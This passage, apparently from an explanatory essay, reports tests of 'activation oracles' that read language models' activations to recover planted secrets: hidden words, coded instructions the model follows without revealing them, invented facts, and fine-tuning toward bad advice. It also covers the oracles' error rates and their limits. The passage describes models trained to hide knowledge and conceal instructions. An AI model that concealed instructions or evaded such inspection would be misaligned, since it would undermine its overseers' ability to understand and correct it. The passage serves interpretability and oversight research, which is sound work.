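Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on secrets from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a benchmark that includes new versions of the guessing game. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 35%, which counted a word as recovered if any of ten attempts succeeded. The models in the new versions were also trained mostly on ordinary conversations, to make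 the secret less conspicuous in their activations. On another task, in which the model follows a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier interpretability method scored 52%.

In a third test, models learned invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite food. The oracle received only the activations for "My name is" followed by a name. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions about these facts correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The open models themselves answered more than 80% correctly when asked directly, so their oracles missed most of the facts the models could recall.

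The fourth test comes closest to searching for something nobody has named. The researchers trained models to give bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports, then subtracted the original model's activations from the new model's on the same harmless prompt. They gave the oracle the difference and, without mentioning advice or harm, asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An automated investigator using the oracle's replies could usually tell what subject the new training covered, such as risky finance, but not that something was wrong with the model. These results matched those of an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. The test requires a copy of the model from before the change, which doesn't exist for an agent whose side effects come from its original training.

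The researchers had planted all these secrets, so they could tell which replies were correct. A reader without that knowledge would often be misled. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles frequently guess wrong and, because they have not learned to express uncertainty, usually answer even when they have little evidence.

Even a correct answer may not come from the model's own knowledge. An oracle could reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this on several existing tasks by giving an ordinary language model only the text. That model did as well as or better than methods that translate activations into words. Like the human simulator in the vault example, such an oracle would report what a reader could infer and miss anything that only the model had worked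 out. Planted secrets are a better test, because the answer isn't in the text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also says that this possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes training on better conversations and on text the model itself produced, using activations from several layers and positions, and adding those activations more strongly. It says larger gains are likely to come from improving the task of predicting the surrounding words.

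Side effects would allow a stricter test than planted secrets, because people can check a prediction about the world after the agent has acted. Researchers could take an agent's plan in a simulator, ask an oracle how the plan will affect randomly chosen objects, and then let the agent carry it out. Nobody would know the answers in advance. Researchers could also compare the oracle's answers with those of a person who had seen only the plan, to find out whether the oracle was reporting anything that person could not have worked out.
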